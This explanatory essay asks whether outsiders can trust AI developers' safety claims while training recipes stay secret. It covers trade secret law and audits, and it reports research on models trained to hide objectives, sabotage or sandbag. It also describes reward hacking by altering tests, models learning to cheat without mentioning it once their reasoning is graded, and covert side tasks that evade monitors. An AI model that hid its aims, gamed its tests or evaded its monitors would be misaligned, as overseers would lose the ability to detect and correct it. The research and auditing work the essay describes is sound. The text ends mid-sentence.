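# Whether safety assurance can work when training recipes are kept as trade secrets

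## Training recipes, trade secrets and assurance

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, regularly make claims about how safe their models are. Some claims are about what the finished model does, and others are about how the company trained it, such as which texts it left out of the training data, which behaviour it rewarded and which stage of training came last. A training recipe is the full set of these choices, including the data and their proportions, the settings, the rewards, the order of the stages and the code that ran them. Most leading developers keep large parts of the recipe secret, so customers, regulators and the public cannot look up the facts behind claims about training. People disagree about whether anyone can give outsiders good reason to believe such claims while the recipe stays secret.

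### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set in stages during training. Most companies disclose little about these stages, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly everything, so its work gives the clearest view. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights.

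Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The code then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens. The choices that matter here are the hyperparameters and the data mixture. Hyperparameters are settings chosen by the developer rather than learned from the data. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, and for this model it peaked at 0.00014. The data mixture is the list of sources and the share each contributes.

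Finding a good data mixture is expensive, but the result is a short list of percentages that a rival can read in a minute. The K2 Team's account shows why a developer might want to keep that list secret. The team compared three candidates. One was 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction-style data by token count, and another was 23.0% and 13.1%. In test runs with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture won, averaging 40.5 across 13 benchmarks against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. The team also trained 33 small models on each mixture, fitted curves to the results and predicted scores at full size. The web-heavy mixture was predicted to lead by 57.4 to 55.1, and the team followed the prediction.

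Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if the proportion is roughly typical, a competitor with the finished recipe could avoid much of this spending.

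Training data also expose developers to legal risk. Some people who submitted comments for NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US Commerce Department publication, wanted creators to be able to request access to training datasets and look for their own copyrighted works. A developer that publishes its list of sources makes that search easier. Even the K2 Team does not redistribute the public datasets and multilingual text that it took from others.

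After pretraining, the K2 Team continued next-token training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with progressively longer documents, in a stage it calls mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning then helps turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. Developers tend to keep the demonstrations secret, along with who or what wrote them and how they were filtered. The demonstrations are probably the easiest part of a recipe to copy, because a rival who obtained the file could train on it unchanged.

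Reinforcement learning works differently. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a reward function, which may be an ordinary program or another model, scores each attempt. The K2 Team used a variant of a published method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which each attempt competes with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The code then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Small numbers in the reward function can shape behaviour that people care about. When the K2 Team trained its model to admit ignorance, a correct answer to an answerable question scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.25. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0.25. The average is about 0.31, so the admission falls slightly below it and training discourages it a little.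 If the other three attempts are all wrong, the average drops to about 0.06 and the admission is the best of the group. Guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right exceeds one in four. If the team had set the score for an admission to 0, a guess at an answerable question could never have scored worse than an admission. The number would be useful to a rival, and also to anyone investigating why a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

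Developers also have a security reason to keep rewards and safety training secret, because an attacker who knows which tricks a company has trained its model to resist can try others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how they think people might misuse models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A training recipe also includes the order of the stages. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and then ran a final round of supervised fine-tuning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another open family of models, describes the more familiar order, in which reinforcement learning starts from models that have already been fine-tuned. An outsider who learns that a model went through both stages therefore does not know which came last, and a true statement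 about one stage may leave out what a later stage did to the model.

A written recipe also does not always match the actual training run. Outsiders know of one example because the K2 Team reported it. Through an oversight, a credential in the team's training environment initially gave access to its private code repositories, where the models being trained could find solutions to their tasks.

Competition strengthens all these motives. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say that fierce competition for engineers and limited intellectual property protection push AI companies towards trade secret litigation. For example, xAI sued OpenAI, but a US judge dismissed the suit, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

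Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training recipe. *Instella* (2025), a paper on a small open model, notes that most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come without their training data or full training recipe. Researchers can run these models but cannot fully reproduce them. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the term "model flow" for the full set of stages, saved intermediate versions, data points and dependencies that a fully open project publishes. The K2 Team, for example, published 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs.

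### What makes a recipe a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers scientific, technical and engineering information in any form, including methods, processes and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, model wording from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, turns this into a test of actual secrecy, reasonable measures and value from secrecy.

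Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has the same three elements. Information counts as secret if people in the field do not generally know it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A developer can therefore build a training recipe entirely from published methods and still hold a trade secret in how it combined them.

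Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent in that it gives the owner no exclusive right. A patent holder can stop everyone else from using an invention for a fixed term, in exchange for publishing a full description of it. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing, but both US and EU law allow a competitor to discover the same information independently or to reverse-engineer a product it lawfully has, although in the EU a contract may forbid reverse engineering. Once the information becomes public, the owner cannot make it secret again, which helps explain why developers hesitate to show a recipe to anyone.

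Trade secret law does let companies show a recipe to others in confidence, though. In Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp. (1974), a company had spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former employees who had signed agreements not to disclose what they learned joined a new competitor, which grew one within about eight months of its founding. The US Supreme Court upheld the state law that protected the company and restated an old rule that an owner does not lose secrecy by revealing the information "in confidence, and under an implied obligation not to use or disclose it". The owner may share it this way with licensees and with employees who need it.

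Modern statutes keep the rule. Under the United States Code, a person who learns a trade secret under a duty of secrecy and then discloses it without consent commits misappropriation. The European Union directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Its recitals treat it as lawful for auditors to acquire trade secrets in audits that the law requires or permits, and they leave the auditors' duty of confidentiality in force. A developer can therefore give an auditor confidential access, meaning access to non-public information that the auditor may not pass on, and the recipe remains a trade secret. The recipe could still leak in practice, and NTIA lists leaks among the main risks of outside access.

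### Assurance and the claims it covers

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check the claim themselves. A good reputation or a well-designed website can easily produce confidence, but it is harder to justify that confidence to someone who never sees the underlying evidence. An auditor is an independent private or public party that checks a developer's claims to provide this assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

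How hard it is to check a safety claim without the training recipe depends on the claim. An outcome claim is about what the finished model does or can do, such as "The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, however a user phrases the request." Testers can challenge that claim by trying different phrasings, and each attempt provides evidence even if they never cover them all. A process claim is about how the developer made the model, such as "We removed every document on making nerve agents from the pretraining data." The direct evidence for that claim is in the developer's files. NTIA observes that the access an evaluator needs varies with the question. It says inputs and outputs may be enough to show whether a system discriminates unlawfully, while other questions require access to data, design decisions or parts of the model itself.

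The two kinds of claim often depend on each other. A benchmark score is an outcome claim, but it means little if the test questions were in the training data, so anyone who reads it as a measure of ability also relies on a process claim. The K2 Team searched its training data for overlaps with the benchmarks it reports and had removed 88,625 documents by the time it compiled its figures. Two versions of one general-knowledge test accounted for about 85% of the matches. The team concedes that the search would miss paraphrased or translated questions. Readers can judge this process claim because the team published its method and much of the data. If the data mixture were secret, they would have only the score and the developer's word to go on.

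A representation is a formal statement of fact that an auditor relies on without checking it. Financial auditors routinely ask a company's managers to sign such statements. In AI, a representation might concern a model's written reasoning, which is the text it produces while working out an answer. A developer might write to its auditor, "At no stage of training did any reward function receive the model's written reasoning." This is a process claim because it describes training. It becomes a representation when the auditor relies on it, and to that extent a reader of the audit report still depends on the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that less demanding audits rely more heavily on information from the company.

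### The argument that secrecy defeats assurance

The case against assurance under secrecy has five premises.

1. Some safety claims rest on facts about training.
2. Tests of the finished model cannot settle those facts.
3. Outsiders cannot learn the facts by inference, from what developers publish, or through disclosure that the law requires.
4. Telling an auditor in confidence does not give everyone else good reason to believe.
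5. The developer cannot prove the facts without revealing the recipe.

Therefore, for those claims, assurance fails.

The conclusion does not apply to claims about outcomes that testing can settle, so it does not imply that nobody can trust a secretive developer. The argument must also be made separately for each claim. If a particular fact can be established in any way, the argument fails for that fact, even if it succeeds for others. "Cannot" may mean impossible in principle or only impractical with present methods, and the problem would be permanent only in the first case.

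A critic who denies that safety claims rest on training at all has to show that only a model's behaviour matters. That means showing that every claim about the training process can be either restated as a claim about outcomes or dropped with no loss of confidence. The nerve-agent filter is a fair test of this view. If testers could establish that a model lacks knowledge of nerve agents, few people would care what the developer had filtered.

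Tests can settle a fact about training only if some measurement of the model's answers or weights differs depending on whether the fact is true. That measurement would also have to work on models whose history the tester does not know, and when the developer has an interest in the result and has had time to prepare.

Outsiders could learn the facts in three ways, any one of which would refute the premise. Researchers might recover a data mixture from a model's outputs or weights, a kind of reverse engineering that trade secret law generally permits. A legislature might compel disclosure. Or a developer might publish only the relevant fact, such as whether reward functions received the written reasoning, since this reveals little of the recipe. An unsupported statement would be only another claim, so the developer would also have to publish evidence, as the K2 Team did with its logs and intermediate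 versions.

Brundage and colleagues take the opposite view of confidential access. They propose that auditors read non-public material and publish conclusions others can rely on, and they argue that many other industries already work this way. For this to work, readers would need a way to tell a careful audit from one beholden to the developer without seeing what the auditor saw. They might look at who paid for the audit, what the auditor could inspect, which statements it took on trust, and what it stands to lose by being wrong. If readers still couldn't tell a careless audit from a rigorous one, the objection that confidential access can't support public assurance would stand.

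Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to construct a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. To overturn the last premise, a developer would have to produce such a proof, or comparably strong evidence from sealed records or tamper-resistant hardware, for a training run of realistic size at an affordable cost. The developer would also have to tie the proof to the model that customers use and cover every stage of its training. A proof that covered only reinforcement learning, for example, would not show what the developer did in later fine-tuning.

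## Safety claims that testing the finished model cannot settle

Car safety inspectors crash a car into a barrier and measure what happens to the dummy, without asking for the recipe of the steel. If AI safety works the same way, it hardly matters that training recipes are secret.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give a careful version of this objection. They compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model, and argue that only the trained model shows how the system will behave. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI hiring system discriminates against women. The same dataset can produce a fair system or an unfair one, depending on how the developer uses it, and the same procedure can produce very different models from different data. With the trained model, the auditor can submit applications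 and compare the decisions. Cen and colleagues liken this access to crash-testing a car and think it is more than enough in many cases. They also judge the training procedure the item most likely to expose trade secrets, so a developer who hands it over takes the biggest risk to provide evidence that cannot establish how the system will behave.

The comparison with cars is weak in one respect. Engineers can generalise from a few crashes, since a car that protects the dummy at one speed will almost certainly protect it at a slightly lower one, but a language model's answer can change completely when a few words of the prompt change. Good tests record what a model does, not what it says about itself, so Tlaie and Farrell are unfair to them in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) when they say that outside evaluation through prompts and replies mostly amounts to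 asking a machine whether it is safe. But they are right that behaviour can vary with the setting in which a company deploys a model, and testers see only the settings they think to try.

### Claims that tests settle

Testing works best for claims that a model can do something. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model had to break into a practice network along a 32-step attack path. It reached step 17 on average and completed the path in one of ten attempts, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This conclusion required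 no facts about Moonshot's training data. The practice network had no active defenders, so the result may not carry over to better-protected targets, but knowing the training recipe would not settle that either.

Testers can also settle whether a model refuses a particular request today, by making the request many times. The answer applies only to the version they tested, which a company that hosts its own model can replace the next day.

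With enough requests, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in 1,000. A tester who drew 3,000 requests at random would see no failures only about 5% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Seeing no failures in 3,000 requests is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of real users, which isn't true when an attacker searches for the one phrasing that works. It also assumes that the model treats test requests and real ones alike, which isn't true if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

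### When the test questions were in the training data

Some test results mean different things depending on what happened in training, and leaked questions are the simplest case. If a model has memorised a share *m* of a test's answers and would get a share *a* of the remaining questions right, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorised a fifth of the answers and can work out 60% of the rest scores 68%, the same as a model that has memorised nothing and can work out 68%. A reader cannot tell the two apart from the score alone.

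Most of the matches in the K2 Team's search for leaked questions came from a single test, so a leak can compromise one benchmark and barely affect the others. The search does not measure how much the leak would have raised the scores. To measure that, someone would have to train a second model on the uncleaned data and compare the two models' scores.

Leaked test questions make a model look more capable on ability tests, and they can also make it look safer than it is. A model that has seen the questions on a refusal test may have learned to refuse those questions while still answering the same requests in other words.

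Testers can avoid this problem without seeing the recipe by writing new questions after training ends and keeping them private. They then have to write a new test whenever the old one might have leaked.

### Models with something to hide

Fresh questions do not help much if a model has learned to conceal what the tester is looking for. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 study of this problem, a blind auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, even where people would prefer something else. They taught it 52 invented biases of these reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to hide the objective of seeking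 high scores when asked about it.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The experiment had only one team in the restricted condition, which is too few to prove that auditors need to see inside a model, though it is often taken as proof. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. If the data was the main reason they succeeded, the result supports the claim that facts about training matter. If the main reason was the weights, a developer could give an auditor the finished model and keep the recipe secret.

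Later experiments had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's own work. With help from an automated testing agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The audit was an easy case because the researchers had not trained these models to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder one. Testers who knew nothing about how five models had been trained had to say which were concealing their abilities. They classified one of the five correctly, and two once they could fine-tune the models.

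Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer much better statistics in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was correct.

Part of the result favours the crash-test view, because better tests found much more without using the training recipe. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts. No tool that looked inside the model did as well. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, conversation alone exposed the bias in one run of 16, while two of the prompting tools each exposed it in 15.

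But the success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from demonstrations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest.

An auditor who finds nothing therefore needs to know which sort of model was on the table. Imagine that the auditor starts out thinking a hidden behaviour is as likely as not, and never raises a false alarm. If *d* is the chance of finding a behaviour that exists, then after one search that finds nothing

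chance that a hidden behaviour remains = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

At a detection rate of 51.3%, the chance falls from 50% to about 33%. At 22.2% it falls only to about 44%, so the auditor has learned very little from the search. Real auditors do raise false alarms, and nobody should apply these percentages to a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best approximates future models. But if the method is secret, an outside auditor cannot make an informed guess about which rate is closer.

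Testers who knew how a model was trained would also know where to look. One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, because a tester had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. Anyone who had read the training demonstrations would have known about it at once. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with two models that performed almost identically on benign test data, although one had been trained on data containing hidden harmful behaviour.

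### What a data filter adds

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come close to answering whether it would still matter what a developer had filtered out if testers could show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They used related facts that are harmless in themselves as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter stage that followed.

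The team compared the filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data and then given a safeguard, which was extra training that scrambles its processing of harmful text. They first had to repair the main test, because always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%. On the standard tests, the two approaches did about equally well. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not chosen for its biology content, quickly undid the added safeguard and left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

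The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models learned some of the missing knowledge but still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The team ran no attack longer than 10,000 steps, so the study doesn't show how many more it would take to undo the filtering.

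Two models with similar test results had very different weaknesses because they were trained differently. Someone who thinks testing the finished model is enough can answer that the fine-tuning attack was itself such a test, only a harsher one. Anyone with the weights can repeat it, and the claim "we filtered the data" then becomes "the model stays below this score after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning", which requires no trust in the developer. This answer seems largely right for open-weight models. It is weaker for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts, because they cannot run the attack and cannot easily distinguish a model that does not know something from one that has learned not to mention it.

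Even a true claim about filtering supports less than people tend to assume. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, and no defence the team tried survived fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. Co-author Stephen Casper went further than the experiments do when he said, in a statement published by the University of Oxford, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now worries that the paper was too optimistic and calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. O'Brien also notes that Anthropic got similar results from filtering and OpenAI got negative ones. This disagreement would be easier to resolve if companies described their filters. When the paper appeared, several developers had said they filtered pretraining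 data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Where a model and its data came from

A claim by Moonshot shows why a model's history matters as well as its latest round of training. In October 2026 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The new model still outperformed its predecessor.

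Outsiders can measure how well the model hacks. Government testers did this for Kimi K3, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. But outsiders cannot measure the filter's effect without also testing the unfiltered version, which a developer has strong reason not to release because it would be more dangerous.

Test scores also cannot show whether the data removal covered all of the model's training or only the upgrade. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that the company trained the existing model further. Kimi K3 could already get halfway along NIST's attack path. If it learned to do so from material in its pretraining data, leaving such material out of the later stages would not remove that knowledge. "We removed the data" is therefore a much stronger claim if it covers pretraining too.

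Training data that look harmless can still pass on traits of the model that generated them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect depended on teacher and student sharing the same base model. A developer could therefore inspect every line of such a dataset and truthfully report that it contained only numbers, yet overlook the importance of which model wrote them.

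In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Even with LoRA, whether the effect appeared depended on the size of the addition, and it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not show it at all.

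The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a company places before each conversation. In one experiment the trait was a love of wolves, and the system prompt used during fine-tuning identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that identified the student as Qwen, so a tester who chose the wrong prompt would have judged the student normal.

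Given these findings, a developer who adjusts all the weights may have little to fear from subliminal learning, but outsiders need to know the training recipe to tell whether a developer does so. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not give details of how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues studied open-weight models instead, and outsiders cannot say whether the reassuring result applies to OpenAI's models.

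More generally, harmful training data can pass a developer's screening, so a clean screening report does not prove that the data were safe.

### Claims about training itself

Some safety claims are about what happened during development, and no test of the finished model can confirm them, however good the test is. A developer may say that it left private medical records out of the training data, or that no reward function ever received the model's written reasoning. A tester who gets the model to recite a patient's file has refuted the first claim, but failing to do so doesn't confirm it, because a model can be trained on a file without memorising it. Cen and colleagues, though sympathetic to crash tests, accept that evidence beyond the model is sometimes needed. Someone who challenges a decision made by AI may want to trace the developer's choices that led to it, and the trained model alone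 contains no record of them.

Not all of these are safety claims. Whether a company had permission to use medical records matters a great deal to the patients, but it is little help in predicting what the model will do. The first premise, that some safety claims rest on facts about training, holds mainly because some of those facts bear on future behaviour that testers have no good way to sample, such as a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger or a trait inherited from another model.

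The crash-test objection holds for claims that a model can do something, and for claims about its behaviour on requests that testers can sample fairly, its resistance to a specified attack that they can carry out themselves, and its scores on benchmarks with new questions. It fails for claims about what a developer did, and for claims about what a particular training choice achieved when only the developer has the comparison model. With present methods, it also fails for claims that a model has no hidden behaviour, though this may change. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in more than half its runs using only prompts and replies, and nothing in principle stops testers from doing better.

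## Whether a model's written reasoning was graded in training

One process claim is that no reward in a model's training depended on its written reasoning. This matters for safety because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported training runs in which rewards accidentally depended on the reasoning, and some of those runs produced models that the companies released.

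### How grading changes the reasoning

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching only the model's actions and answers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning might be so revealing because developers normally grade only the final result. Training then changes the reasoning only to the extent that the change helps the model reach results that score well. A model is not penalised for writing "I'll change the test instead of fixing the bug" in its reasoning, even if it would be penalised for admitting this in its answer.

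Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task that is too hard for it, and the attempts are compared using the K2 Team's formula. Two attempts are honest, fail and score 0. The other two cheat by altering the tests and score 1, and one of these mentions the cheating in its reasoning. If the reward function grades only the results, the average score is 0.5 and both cheating attempts have an advantage of 1. If it also grades the reasoning and gives 0 to the attempt that mentions cheating, the average drops to 0.25 and the other cheating attempt's advantage rises to about 1.73. Training then discourages disclosing the cheating and encourages cheating silently more strongly than before.

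Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in a real model in 2025. They had a reasoning model complete partly written software and make all its tests pass, while GPT-4o monitored its reasoning and actions. GPT-4o was very good at spotting attempts to subvert the tests. The team then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward. The model behaved better after a little of this training, but with more it learned to cheat without writing down its intention, and GPT-4o often missed the cheating.

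Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. They use it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the run's figures on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

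The 61% fall is in vocabulary, not in the number of hacks or even the number the model openly mentioned. If hacks grew at the same rate as those features of the solutions, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and not part of training any production model, so it doesn't show how much exposure a large model can take before its reasoning stops being informative.

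If a model's written reasoning never mentions cheating, the model may not be cheating, or training may have taught it to omit it. A monitor can't distinguish these cases from the reasoning alone.

### What the companies found

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) conceded that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Misunderstandings about this inside the company became clear only when METR, an outside evaluator, asked about it. Anthropic says that lessons from the pilot supported changes to its training intended to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

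In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning. In February 2026 it disclosed, in the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, that a technical error had exposed some reasoning to the reward. The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood puts the exposure at under 0.01% of the samples, most of them near the end of training.

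Two months later, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a much larger error. Reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The larger error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic had found only the smaller one when it published the Opus 4.6 system card.

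Anthropic later estimated that the same kind of leak that affected Mythos Preview had also affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Webull, an investing platform that carries company news. Anthropic said new controls should bring the figure below 0.1%.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error. It says its guess is that many groups were writing training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of the grading in all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the problem in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Both estimates benefit from hindsight, since whoever checked would have had to know what to look for. The complaint that such errors recurred after the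 first is harder to answer. Redwood does not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's case that its models were safe did not rely heavily on their written reasoning.

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, and said it had heard that people there worked hard at it. But OpenAI then built an automated system for detecting graded reasoning, ran it over past training runs and found accidental grading in several released models, despite its policy against the practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Both OpenAI and informed outsiders had believed that the company was following its policy.

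### Whether the errors did any damage

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had much effect, for two main reasons. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. The models' reasoning also stayed about as easy to monitor throughout the affected training, based on a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper that had listed accidental pressure on reasoning as a danger. The company also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

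Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the accident would otherwise have caused. The rest concerns effects too rare for either measurement to detect. For example, the model might have mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might have marked it down only in those. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, that would be 1.5 in 100,000 attempts, although the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. The model might then learn never to mention the goal, without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a perhaps 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

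Whether such weak pressure could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total, because a tiny share of an enormous run may still be a lot of training. OpenAI left that number out because it is commercially sensitive, so a trade secret directly limits what outsiders can conclude about safety. The reviewer calls the number the most important fact missing from the company's post. OpenAI partly made up for the omission with experiments that graded reasoning on purpose. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear faster than they would.

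How persuasive this is depends on how much a reader already trusts OpenAI, though assurance is supposed to work for suspicious readers too. The reviewer considers the post very reasonable for someone who assumes the missing facts support it, but "absolutely not convincing" for someone who suspects the company chose its evidence to persuade.

Anthropic was less sure about its own error. It thought the exposure had plausibly affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets, but did not know how much. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, asks a model to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never succeeded. This difference can't show whether the error contributed, partly because Opus 4.6, an obvious comparison, had the same error.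 The public version of Anthropic's report also omits some content from its description of the error in the two older models, to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic's models might have had misleading reasoning even without these accidents. Anthropic selected some of its demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning using filters with access to the reasoning. This involved no reward, so a developer could do it and still truthfully make the claim about rewards. Anthropic also starts training new models on transcripts from older ones, a chain that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewards for good answers can also change the reasoning as a side effect, because the two are not entirely separate within a model. Redwood Research suspects that influences like these did more than the accidents to make Anthropic's models less open in their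 reasoning than OpenAI's. The claim about rewards therefore rules out only one cause of misleading reasoning, which may not be the biggest.

### Checking a sample of episodes

The simplest way to check the claim is to pick episodes at random and look at exactly what the reward function received. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a model with random requests. If a share *f* of episodes is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one faulty episode is

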